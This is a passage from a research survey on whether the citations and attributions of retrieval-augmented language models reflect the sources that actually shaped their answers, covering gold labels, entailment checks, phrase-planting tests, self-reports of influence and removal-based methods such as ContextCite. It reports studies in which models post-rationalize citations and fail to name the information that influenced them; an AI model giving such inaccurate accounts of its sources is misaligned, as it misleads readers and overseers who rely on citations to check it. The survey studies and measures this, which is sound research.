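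Other work comes closer to treating gold labels as a record of what the system used. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) tests a counterfactual attribution method by checking whether the top-scoring evidence comes from the same web address as the gold answer. The paper calls this a proxy for ground truth and says that labels for individual pieces of evidence would be ideal. Such labels would locate the supporting text more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the system used it.

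Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, treat the two questions separately. Their system retrieves ten documents for each HotpotQA question, and a small Qwen2.5 model answers the question and cites up to two of them. They score the citations by comparing the cited titles with those of the gold paragraphs. Over 7,405 questions, the average citation F1 was 71.55%, while 53.53% of the answers were correct according to a simple string comparison. So the model often cited the right articles for answers that were marked wrong, though some of those answers may have been right.

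They also examined one question in more detail by deleting each of the ten documents in turn. The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two gold articles, for a perfect score. But by the researchers' measure, one of the cited documents had only weak influence, and seven uncited documents had more.

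Those counts need caution because a document could fall below the cutoff for "influential" and still have a large measured effect. The measure compares the wording of the answers and the citations before and after each deletion, and it has a maximum of 1. The ten documents averaged 0.97, so even the least influential must have scored about 0.7 or more, and the cutoff was at least the median of the ten scores. Although the example doesn't reliably identify the documents that affected the output, it does show that a perfect match with the gold titles isn't enough to identify them.

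### Faithful systems that disagree with people

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each label, and proposed several scores for agreement with those marks. One is based on intersection over union, which is the number of words that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. If a person marks ten words and a system picks eight of them plus four others, the intersection over union is 8/14, or 0.57. A value above 0.5 counts as a match, and the matches count toward an F1 score. Another score, for methods that give every word a weight instead of picking a passage, is higher when the marked words rank near the top by weight.

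DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with people measures plausibility and doesn't establish that a model relied on the text. Their results offer a way to test this, because some of their systems have two components, one that selects text and one that makes the prediction from the selected text alone. They regard these systems as inherently faithful because they know what text the predicting component received. If agreement with people tracked faithfulness, all of these systems should score well.

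Agreement scores for systems that are faithful by design ranged from 0 to 0.84. One such system, tested on film reviews, learned which text to select without using human marks. It classified reviews as positive or negative with an F1 of 0.920, but its selections matched the human-marked passages with an F1 of only 0.012. A version that also learned from the marks scored 0.914 on classification and 0.124 on agreement. Training on the marks thus raised this measure of plausibility about tenfold, although both versions are equally faithful by design. Counting individual words instead of matching passages reverses the order, with 0.322 for the version trained without the marks and 0.285 for the other. The choice of agreement score can therefore decide which system looks better when neither is more faithful.

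"Faithful by design" slightly overstates the case, since the predicting component may ignore part of the text it receives. This still doesn't make the agreement score a valid measure of faithfulness, because a component that sees only text the annotators left unmarked can't be using the text they marked.

Methods that weight words show a similar split. On the film reviews, attention weights agreed with human annotations better than the scores from LIME did. LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's behaviour on altered inputs, did better when the researchers removed the highlighted words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes this as a contradiction in the field, because researchers use human-marked text as the gold standard even though text that resembles it may do poorly on tests of how a model's prediction depends on the highlighted text.

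### Checking whether the citation supports the statement

Many questions have no gold evidence, and a long answer may contain dozens of statements. For these, researchers usually test whether each statement follows from the passages it cites. The best-known framework is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write its rule as

rᵢ = NLI( Cᵢ joined together, Rᵢ )

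Here Rᵢ is a statement in the answer and Cᵢ is the set of passages it cites. The rating rᵢ is 1 if the statement follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't. NLI stands for natural language inference. The judge can be a person or a trained model. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, uses this check to measure citation recall. It also tests each citation separately to measure precision.

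Suppose an answer states that the Lomako reserve protects an animal once called the pygmy chimpanzee. An entailment check fails the answer if it cites only the bonobo paragraph, which doesn't mention the reserve, but passes it if it cites both paragraphs. This test is more flexible than comparing citations with gold labels, because it can credit a valid passage that no annotator saw. It still doesn't show whether the model used the passage, since the answer would also pass if the model remembered the whole fact and found the citations afterwards.

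Xu and colleagues think entailment is also an incomplete measure of citation quality for readers. In one of their examples, a law of physics is cited to the script of a science-fiction film. The cited passage supports the statement, but a physics book would be a better source. They had people rate the citations of four models on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared several automatic scores with the ratings for 1,000 responses. For individual statements, the correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for the automatic version of AIS recall and 0.73 for their own metric, which also takes into account the passages the answer didn't cite.

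Their annotators also sorted statements by origin and agreed almost perfectly, tracing 87.0% to the retrieved passages and 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. They attributed a statement to the model's own knowledge only if its content appeared nowhere in the passages, the question or the rest of the answer, so they would assign a fact the model recalled to a passage if the passage also contained it. Their agreement therefore shows where a reader can find the content, and models could have taken much more than 3.1% of the statements from memory.

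The automatic checks are less dependable than they look, even as measures of support. Ding and colleagues compared eight of them with human judgments on four datasets of cited answers. The table shows three: a standard NLI model, BERTScore (which compares the meanings of words), and MiniCheck (a model trained to check claims against documents). Each figure is the probability that a supported statement scores higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance.

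| Dataset | NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight checks on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. It also came first on a fifth dataset with long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. When the check with the best average on three datasets was used on the fourth, it scored on average 0.17 below the best check for that dataset. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, scoring on average 0.04 below the best.

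Using a language model as the judge avoided the worst failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about a hundred times as much, and 15% of its scores were missing or unusable. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other about which statements had support (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Agreement between two models is therefore a poor substitute for checking some examples by hand. Ding and colleagues recommend checking examples from the dataset in question before choosing a metric.

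### Should human labels play any part in judging faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that neither human judgments nor gold labels should be used to evaluate whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. People can't judge this, because if they already understood the model's process they wouldn't need the explanation. Gold labels reflect people's ideas about what the model should have done, but an explanation should work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. Scoring an attribution method against gold labels therefore rewards plausibility.

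An accurate account of how a model went wrong can score zero against gold labels, and this objection is hard to answer. Researchers can sometimes build a model or a test so that they know in advance what evidence the model will use, so the claim that people can't know this is too strong as a general rule. The claim does hold for HotpotQA's annotators, who saw no model.

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to user studies. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better decisions therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is true of the model.

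One reply is that usefulness may be all that matters. A reader who wants to know whether the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee needs a passage that establishes it, however the model arrived at the answer. On this view, labels of support are the right standard. Radevski and colleagues had 12 people judge whether answers were correct, with different highlights in the text.

| Highlights | Seconds per answer | Correct judgments |
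|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 | 84.1% |
| From the untrained small model | 163.4 | 77.3% |
| From the trained small model | 148.6 | 86.4% |

Good highlights saved time. The two-point gain in accuracy over no highlights is too small to mean much with 12 people. The difference in accuracy with poor highlights, which was lower, is larger and plausible, because readers may stop looking once a highlighted sentence seems to answer the question.

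However, scores against gold labels are also only a rough guide to usefulness. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random facts. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The answer scores correlated with how correct people thought the answers were, but no supporting-fact score correlated with a particular rating of the explanations in the same way. Over successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low or even negative. Schuff and colleagues suggest that developers had been optimising the score itself.

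Only five people rated each system, and they rated how helpful an explanation seemed, which can differ from how much it helps. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a few more points of support F1 will benefit readers.

Another reply is to accept that the premise is often false and check it first. If a test shows that a model's answers to certain questions depend on the gold evidence, then p is high on those questions and a score against gold becomes informative. This is compatible with the view of Jacovi and Goldberg, who reject the idea that a method fails unless it is faithful everywhere and suggest asking for which models, tasks or inputs it is faithful enough to use.

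This approach is sound but limited. It would exclude most HotpotQA questions, because the models that Tao and colleagues tested rarely needed the labelled sentences from both paragraphs. On the remaining questions, the model behaved as the annotators expected, and an attribution method may do worse on the excluded ones. A method that misses a gold passage on the remaining questions has made an error, but one that adds an unlabelled passage may be right, because a model that depends on the gold text may also use other text. Once researchers have run the deletion test, they already know much of what they wanted the attribution method to find. The labelled questions are mainly useful for checking a method that needs less compute before applying it where deletion tests would need too much.

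### What different uses of citations require

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls attributions "corroborative" if they point to sources that support a statement and "contributive" if they point to sources that helped cause it. The paper argues that many applications need both. People who use citations to oversee an AI system have at least three purposes, and gold labels suit only one of them.

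A person checking a claim needs a trustworthy source that supports it. Gold evidence and entailment are suitable standards for this purpose, subject to the errors described above. A citation can be useful even if the model found it after writing the answer. If the model produced the bonobo's former name from its parameters and then attached the right paragraph, the reader can still confirm the name from that paragraph.

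Gold labels are close to useless for finding out whether a model relied on a bad source, such as a false page planted among the documents it reads or a study that its publisher has withdrawn. An overseer needs to know which sources influenced the output, including any that the model didn't cite, but gold labels mark only good evidence. For example, a method that correctly traced a wrong answer to one of Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs would get a lower score against the gold labels for doing so.

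*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines scores that fit this purpose better, comparing the sources a model names with a separate measure of which ones influenced the answer. Leaving out an influential source is an omission, and naming a source that had no influence is a false attribution. The overall score doesn't depend on how many sources were influential, so a model that always names its sources, or never does, gets 0.50. An overseer looking for a planted page should care more about omissions, because an omission can leave the page undiscovered, while a false attribution wastes some time.

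The remaining purpose is to predict what a model will do if a source changes. A company that corrects an error in an internal document may want to know which of its assistant's answers will change. Support labels can't show this, and even a perfect record of what the assistant used might not be enough. The assistant may have taken a figure from the document and still repeat the old figure after the correction, because another file contains it or because the model learned it in training. A document that the assistant didn't use for the original answer could also affect the new one once its contents conflict with the other sources. To find out, the company has to make the change and run the question again, or rely on a method that others have tested on such changes.

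## Do a model's own citations name the sources it used?

When a model puts "[1]" after a statement, a reader usually assumes that the statement came from source 1. Entailment checks can't confirm this, because they measure only whether the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter definition of a good citation and an early test of whether models meet it.

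### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. Document 1 in its context states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cited it, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from its training and it then picked document 1 because it agreed, the output would be identical and the citation still correct, but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization, which means producing an answer first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. A model that matched only on the word "Berlin" might even cite document 2, which doesn't support the answer.

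The definition requires a cited source to support the claim, so it excludes some citations that accurately show where an answer came from. For example, if a planted page misleads a model into making a claim that the page doesn't quite support, a citation of that page would fail the definition, even though it is the citation an overseer most needs.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources, so their citations can't reflect how the model answered. Others write the citations as part of the answer, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. Wallat and colleagues think a model answering from memory should either cite itself as the source or leave the citation out.

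They also say that if a model cites a document faithfully, changing the relevant information in that document should make the model change its statement or reach it in another way. This is hard to test from outside, since a model that keeps its statement may have switched to other evidence. Their experiment instead tests whether the citation stays the same when irrelevant text is added to the context, as it should if the answer doesn't change.

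### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

The experiment used Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer citing them. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for that phrase. A bare phrase is poor support for a statement, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

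When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of the 936 cases (12%) in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. The rate was 57% for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited before and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. That is too strong, because the 57% measures how the model responded to deliberately altered documents, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The researchers also point out that their test assumes the added text doesn't change where the model gets its answer, an assumption they didn't check.

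### How often would the model have cited the passage anyway?

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. A planted phrase is responsible only for citations that wouldn't have occurred without it, so they also ran the model on the same context without the phrase and subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(model cites the passage | no phrase)

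Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers planted the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence. In the new answer, they found the sentence most similar to the original and checked which passage it cited.

The control matters most when the altered passage is one the model had already cited for a different sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the model had cited them, so without the planted phrase the citation rate was 100%. With the phrase, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. This high rate comes from how the researchers chose the cases and is not evidence of frequent post-rationalization.

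Subtracting the control gives −10 to −21 percentage points, but this is no more informative, because the control is 100% and the difference can never be positive. It is better to look only at the sentence the phrase came from. By that measure, planting the phrase moved the citation for 10.6% to 19.7% of sentences, although only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

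The main results concern relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. For these, the control is 0 by construction, because deleting the planted words restores the original context exactly and the model always gives the same output for the same input. For passages swapped in from a different question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control. Without a planted phrase, the models they tested cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages of cited sentences.

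| Dataset | Relevant passage, not cited before | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

RAGTruth uses web text and longer answers, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates, and they advise against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model.

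The control is 0 by construction, so it doesn't show whether appending four unrelated words would also change citations. Any edit might change some, and subtracting the control counts all such changes as effects of the planted phrase. The effect of an unrelated edit is probably small, since the models almost never cited out-of-place passages without the phrase, but appending unrelated words would measure it directly.

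### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, the rate for relevant uncited passages was 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new control can't explain this gap, because it subtracts nothing in this condition. The gap also doesn't show that the larger model is less faithful, since the studies differed in several other ways.

Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep its original citation. The Qwen model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered document. The planted phrases and the search methods that supplied the passages also differed. For 37% of Khan and Bhuyan's Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single article, which left the model little choice of source.

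The studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues counted answers in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every cited sentence they had tested. Reappearance is a poor filter because a model may just be repeating itself. In the newer study, the four chosen words reappeared for this reason in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them.

### Memory or matching words?

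In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the Qwen model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that states this. They then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

The model may have already known the answer and looked for a passage with matching words, which would be post-rationalization. It may instead have read the answer in the Ledger passage and cited the wrong passage because of the matching words. Or it may have taken the answer from the planted words in the second run, in which case its new citation names a source it used. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage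 now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation applies.

A moved citation therefore doesn't show that the answer came from memory. To test for memory, researchers could remove the Ledger passage and the planted words and ask again. If the model could no longer name Ledger, it had probably relied on the text, and only the citation was wrong.

The test does show that wording affects which passage a model cites, even when a better source is available. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that citation decisions in another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching mentions of an entity. But matching words can't be the only factor, because when both studies planted the same kind of phrase in relevant and unrelated passages, the models cited the relevant ones more often.

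The planting test can also miss post-rationalization. Suppose a model answers from memory, then carefully searches the passages for one that supports its answer. A stray four-word fragment won't change its citation, so it will pass the test even though the answer didn't come from any of the passages. The planting rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of citations that models attach to remembered answers.

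### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If learning to answer from search results also taught the agents to cite faithfully, their citations should move to planted phrases less often than the original Qwen model's.

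Search-R1's rate for relevant uncited passages differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points across the four datasets, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search's rate was higher than the original model's on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth was significant.

The sample sizes gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a drop of that size would cut the original model's rate by about half, and on RAGTruth the rate was too low to fall that far. The study could have missed a smaller improvement. For ReSearch on HAGRID, for example, the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of 4.9 points, or about a third of the original rate.

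The agents also worked in an unfamiliar format, with five fixed passages instead of their own searches, so the results don't show how they cite when they search for themselves. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two didn't produce citations for quite the same questions. Still, the lack of a clear gain is what one would expect, because the training reward never depended on which passage an agent cited.

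### Asking the model what mattered

Researchers can ask a model which document affected its answer instead of interpreting its citations. Naphade (2026) tried this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question came with an average of about nine documents, and the model had to name the one whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed. For 26% of the questions, the model named the document whose removal had the largest effect.

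Picking at random from nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model's reports contained some information but were usually wrong. The questions may partly explain the errors, since documents changed this model's answer in only 12.1% of cases across the full dataset. When no single document has much effect, tiny differences can determine which one ranks first, and even a model with good insight into its own behaviour would often name a different one. Naphade also asked the model to predict the effect of removing a document, which may be harder than reporting which documents it relied on.

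*Did the Model Use That?* tests eleven frontier models on an easier question. A user suggests an answer along with a question, and the model has to end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers generated four more answers without it. They classed a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion, but at most once in the four tries without it. They classed it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or if it rejected the suggestion.

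Nine of the eleven models named influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that hadn't mattered. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. No model scored above 0.66 for balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, where guessing scores 0.50.

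These results show that frontier models often fail to report what changed their answers, but the same may not be true when the influence is a document. A model that treats a list of documents as its sources might not count a user's remark as a source to name.

A model that reports its sources poorly could still be drawing on real information about how it answered. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. If a model worked this out by looking back for a document that matched its answer, replacing the document after the answer should change the report, but it never did. When the researchers instead kept the document and replaced the internal state left over from processing the question and answer, every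 report changed to match the new state.

These models therefore based their reports on state left over from answering, which is a better basis for an accurate report than a new search for a matching document. But that state may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models attributed "Paris" to the document, although they gave the same answer when the document was irrelevant. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs whose reports matched their expectations, so they didn't measure how accurate such reports are. A citation also requires choosing among several documents, which is harder than choosing between one document and memory.

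### Frontier models and research agents

Most studies of citations in stronger systems measure whether the cited sources support the answer, not whether they influenced it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) audits models with web search and reports failure rates for citation fidelity from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. The ranking partly reverses for source quality. Anthropic's models did best on fidelity, but about a third of their citations went to blogs, while GPT-5 cited official sources most and had the fewest failures on source quality. Neither score measures whether a source affected the answer.

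*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a citation faithfulness score of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on scientific questions, and 0.758 for a system designed to correct its citations. The paper concludes that the frontier models it tested answered mostly from what they had learned in training. But the score measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and a model could also give an unsupported answer because it misread the text.

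The measured share of unsupported citations depends heavily on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five checkers to the same answers from two research-agent pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The share ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) came closer to testing what causes a citation. They had a GPT-5.4 search agent answer everyday questions and saved everything it read. From these records they picked 113 pairs of documents, each pair from the same search and supporting the same fact. They then changed only the order of the two documents or the presentation of one, and regenerated the final answer.

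A document received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer when it had headings and lists instead of continuous paragraphs, although both versions contained the same facts. The answers didn't contain more citations in total, so how often a model cites a source can depend on how the source is presented. The extra citations may still be faithful, because a well-organised page may be easier to use, and the model may have drawn on it more.

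The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that a search returned first and 42.8% of those returned fifth, but the order itself mattered much less than this gap suggests. Moving the same document ahead of its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points, and a second set of questions showed no effect. Documents near the top probably get more citations mainly because they are more relevant.

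Selvam and Ghosh also found that 15% of decisions about whether to cite a document changed when GPT-5.4 answered again from an identical record. A planting test on such an agent would therefore need several answers with the phrase and several without it, so that random changes aren't mistaken for effects of the phrase. Saved records like theirs would make this test possible even for a commercial model with closed internals.

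### Training models to cite what they used

Since rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to be enough, some researchers have tried to reward the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, compute a reward from the model's own probabilities. For a statement R, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, it is

reward(E) = log P(R | E alone) − log P(R | C without E)

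The reward is high if the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences but not from the rest of the context. If the statement has a probability of 0.6 with only the cited sentences and 0.2 without them, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the model knows the fact from training, the second probability might be 0.5, and the reward falls to about 0.18. Every possible citation then gets a low reward, but the method only ranks citations against each other, so it still attaches the best one to a statement the model remembered.

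Chuang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer citations with higher rewards, which raised its citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9. The score rose to 79.1 when they also chose the best of ten candidate citations for each statement. GPT-4o graded the citations on whether they supported the statements. Because the reward is based on influence, the citations may also have become more faithful, but these scores don't measure that.

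On the same benchmark, ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's influence by deleting parts of the context, scored at most 68.9. Chuang and colleagues think its estimates are less precise. It could also have correctly identified influential sentences that don't support the statement, which a score based on support would count as errors.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that a human author cited in a given passage. It treats this as a proxy for identifying the source, which is one stage of faithful attribution. But the author chose the citation before the model saw the passage, so the reward has the same limitation as gold labels.

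Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows a planted phrase. This would take few resources and would discourage citation by matching words. It wouldn't discourage a model from answering from memory and then finding a passage that supports the answer, because a model that does this already passes the test.

*Did the Model Use That?* reports the most direct attempt so far to train models to name the information they used. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on their own replies, keeping the reasoning and answer but rewriting the final line. The new line named the supplied information if the answer had depended on it and read "none" otherwise. The training data included user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On test questions with user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80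 to 0.85–0.90, and accuracy also improved for the other three types of information. One of the models trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the gain didn't come from learning the format.

Where a model learns to acknowledge influential suggestions also matters. When the researchers trained a model to do so in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 there but only 0.50, which is chance level, in the final answer, so the improvement would not have helped a user who sees only the answer.

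Models could get part of their high scores without knowing what influenced them. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. The rule can't tell whether a suggestion influenced the model when the model might have reached the same answer on its own. The trained models could still tell the difference in those cases, though with errors. Across several types of information, one of them was wrong about 16% of the time.

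This training also teaches a model to leave out sources it could have answered without. If a model can state without any source that people once called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee, the correct final line is "none", even if the bonobo paragraph in its input also gives that name. A reader who wants to check the claim would then have no source to open. A system could avoid this by citing the paragraph as support and stating separately whether the answer depended on it.

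## Can removing or changing passages reveal what the model used?

Researchers can test an attribution without human labels by removing text from the context and running the model again. If the answer changes, it depended on that text, regardless of what the annotators marked. The BNR is one such measure, and the citation tests in which researchers plant a phrase in the wrong document also change the context. Some attribution methods combine the effects of many such changes into a score for each passage.

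### Measuring the effect of a removal

The simplest score is the leave-one-out effect. It is the model's result with the whole context C minus its result without passage i:

effect(i) = v(C) − v(C without i)

The result v can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in Barati and colleagues' test of necessity, or it can be the log-probability of the model's original answer. To measure the log-probability, researchers give the model the altered context followed by the original answer and record the probability it assigns to each word. This is fast because the model doesn't have to write a new answer, and it also detects smaller changes. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "pygmy chimpanzee" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-probability falls by about 0.41. The model will usually still give that answer, in which case the right-or-wrong effect is 0.

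DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for a set of highlighted text, r:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to output j, its original choice, for input x. Suppose a method highlights both gold paragraphs for the bonobo question. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with all ten paragraphs, 0.35 without the highlighted two, and 0.85 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score but, confusingly, a low sufficiency score, because the probability drops little when only the highlighted text remains.

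For methods that give every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also report scores for words ranked at random, because deleting half of a text harms the model's prediction whichever words are removed. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, LIME's ranking scored 0.212 for comprehensiveness, attention scored 0.037 and the random ranking scored 0.034. Deleting the words with the most attention was therefore only slightly more harmful than deleting random ones.

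### Two passages and three kinds of dependence

Suppose a context consists of passages A and B, and the model answers correctly with both. If either passage alone is enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, because one is still there when the other is removed. It also gives both 0 if the model can answer without any text. If the model needs both passages, each gets a score of 1.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to passages, it adds them to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each passage makes when it joins. Two passages have two orders, so the value of A is

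φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either passage is enough, adding A changes the result from 0 to 1 when it comes first and makes no difference when it comes second, so its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If the model needs both passages, A changes the result only when it comes second, so its value is also ½. If the model remembers the answer, A never changes the result, so its value is 0.

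| What the model needs | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Either passage | 1 − 1 = 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both passages | 1 − 0 = 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Neither, because it remembers | 1 − 1 = 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Leave-one-out can't distinguish duplicated evidence from an answer the model gives from memory, because removing one passage leaves the answer unchanged in both cases. Shapley values distinguish those cases, but they can be the same whether two passages duplicate each other or the model must combine them. A company therefore can't tell from Shapley values alone whether withdrawing only one of the passages would change its assistant's answer.

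Neither measure shows which passage the model used. If either passage is enough to produce the answer, A and B get equal scores, even if the model took its answer from A and didn't use B. Activation patching, which changes a model's internal states instead of its input text, is one way to investigate which passage it used.

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search had found at least two gold passages, removing each passage separately and then both together. On 13.7% of the questions, Qwen-3 8B kept its answer when either passage was removed but failed when both were. In one such question, either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was enough to identify the book series in question. This pattern is better described as redundancy, since a model that needed both passages would have failed after losing one. Jain and Vedam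 instead call it "complementary" and describe such passages as jointly necessary.

Removing both passages lowered answer F1 by 0.493 on average, while removing only the first lowered it by 0.205 and removing only the second lowered it by 0.186. For a typical question, however, removing both lowered F1 by only 0.046 more than the more harmful single removal. Most of the gap between the averages must therefore come from questions that depended mainly on one passage, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, rather than from a strong interaction between the two.

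### ContextCite

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible combination of passages, which is 1,024 runs for ten passages. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a much smaller random sample of combinations.

Their method splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It keeps each source with a probability of one half, deletes the rest, and computes the probability p of the model's original response. It repeats this with different random selections, 32 times in the version that needs the least computation. To attribute a single sentence of a long response, it uses the probability of that sentence given the part of the response before it.

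The method then converts each probability to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, but logits have no limits, so they are easier to predict by adding up separate effects. Finally, the method fits a linear model to the results:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in the context and 0 if the method deleted it. The weight wᵢ is the source's attribution score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets many to exactly zero. This suits the data because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually have much effect on a given statement. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to fit weights for 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

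They evaluate attributions with two scores. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring sources together:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

R is the response and Q is the question. A larger drop means the method found sources with more effect on the response. The linear datamodeling score covers all the sources. It is the rank correlation between the predicted effects of a new set of random removals and the actual probabilities. The prediction for each removal is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. A correlation of 1 means the method put all the removals in the right order.

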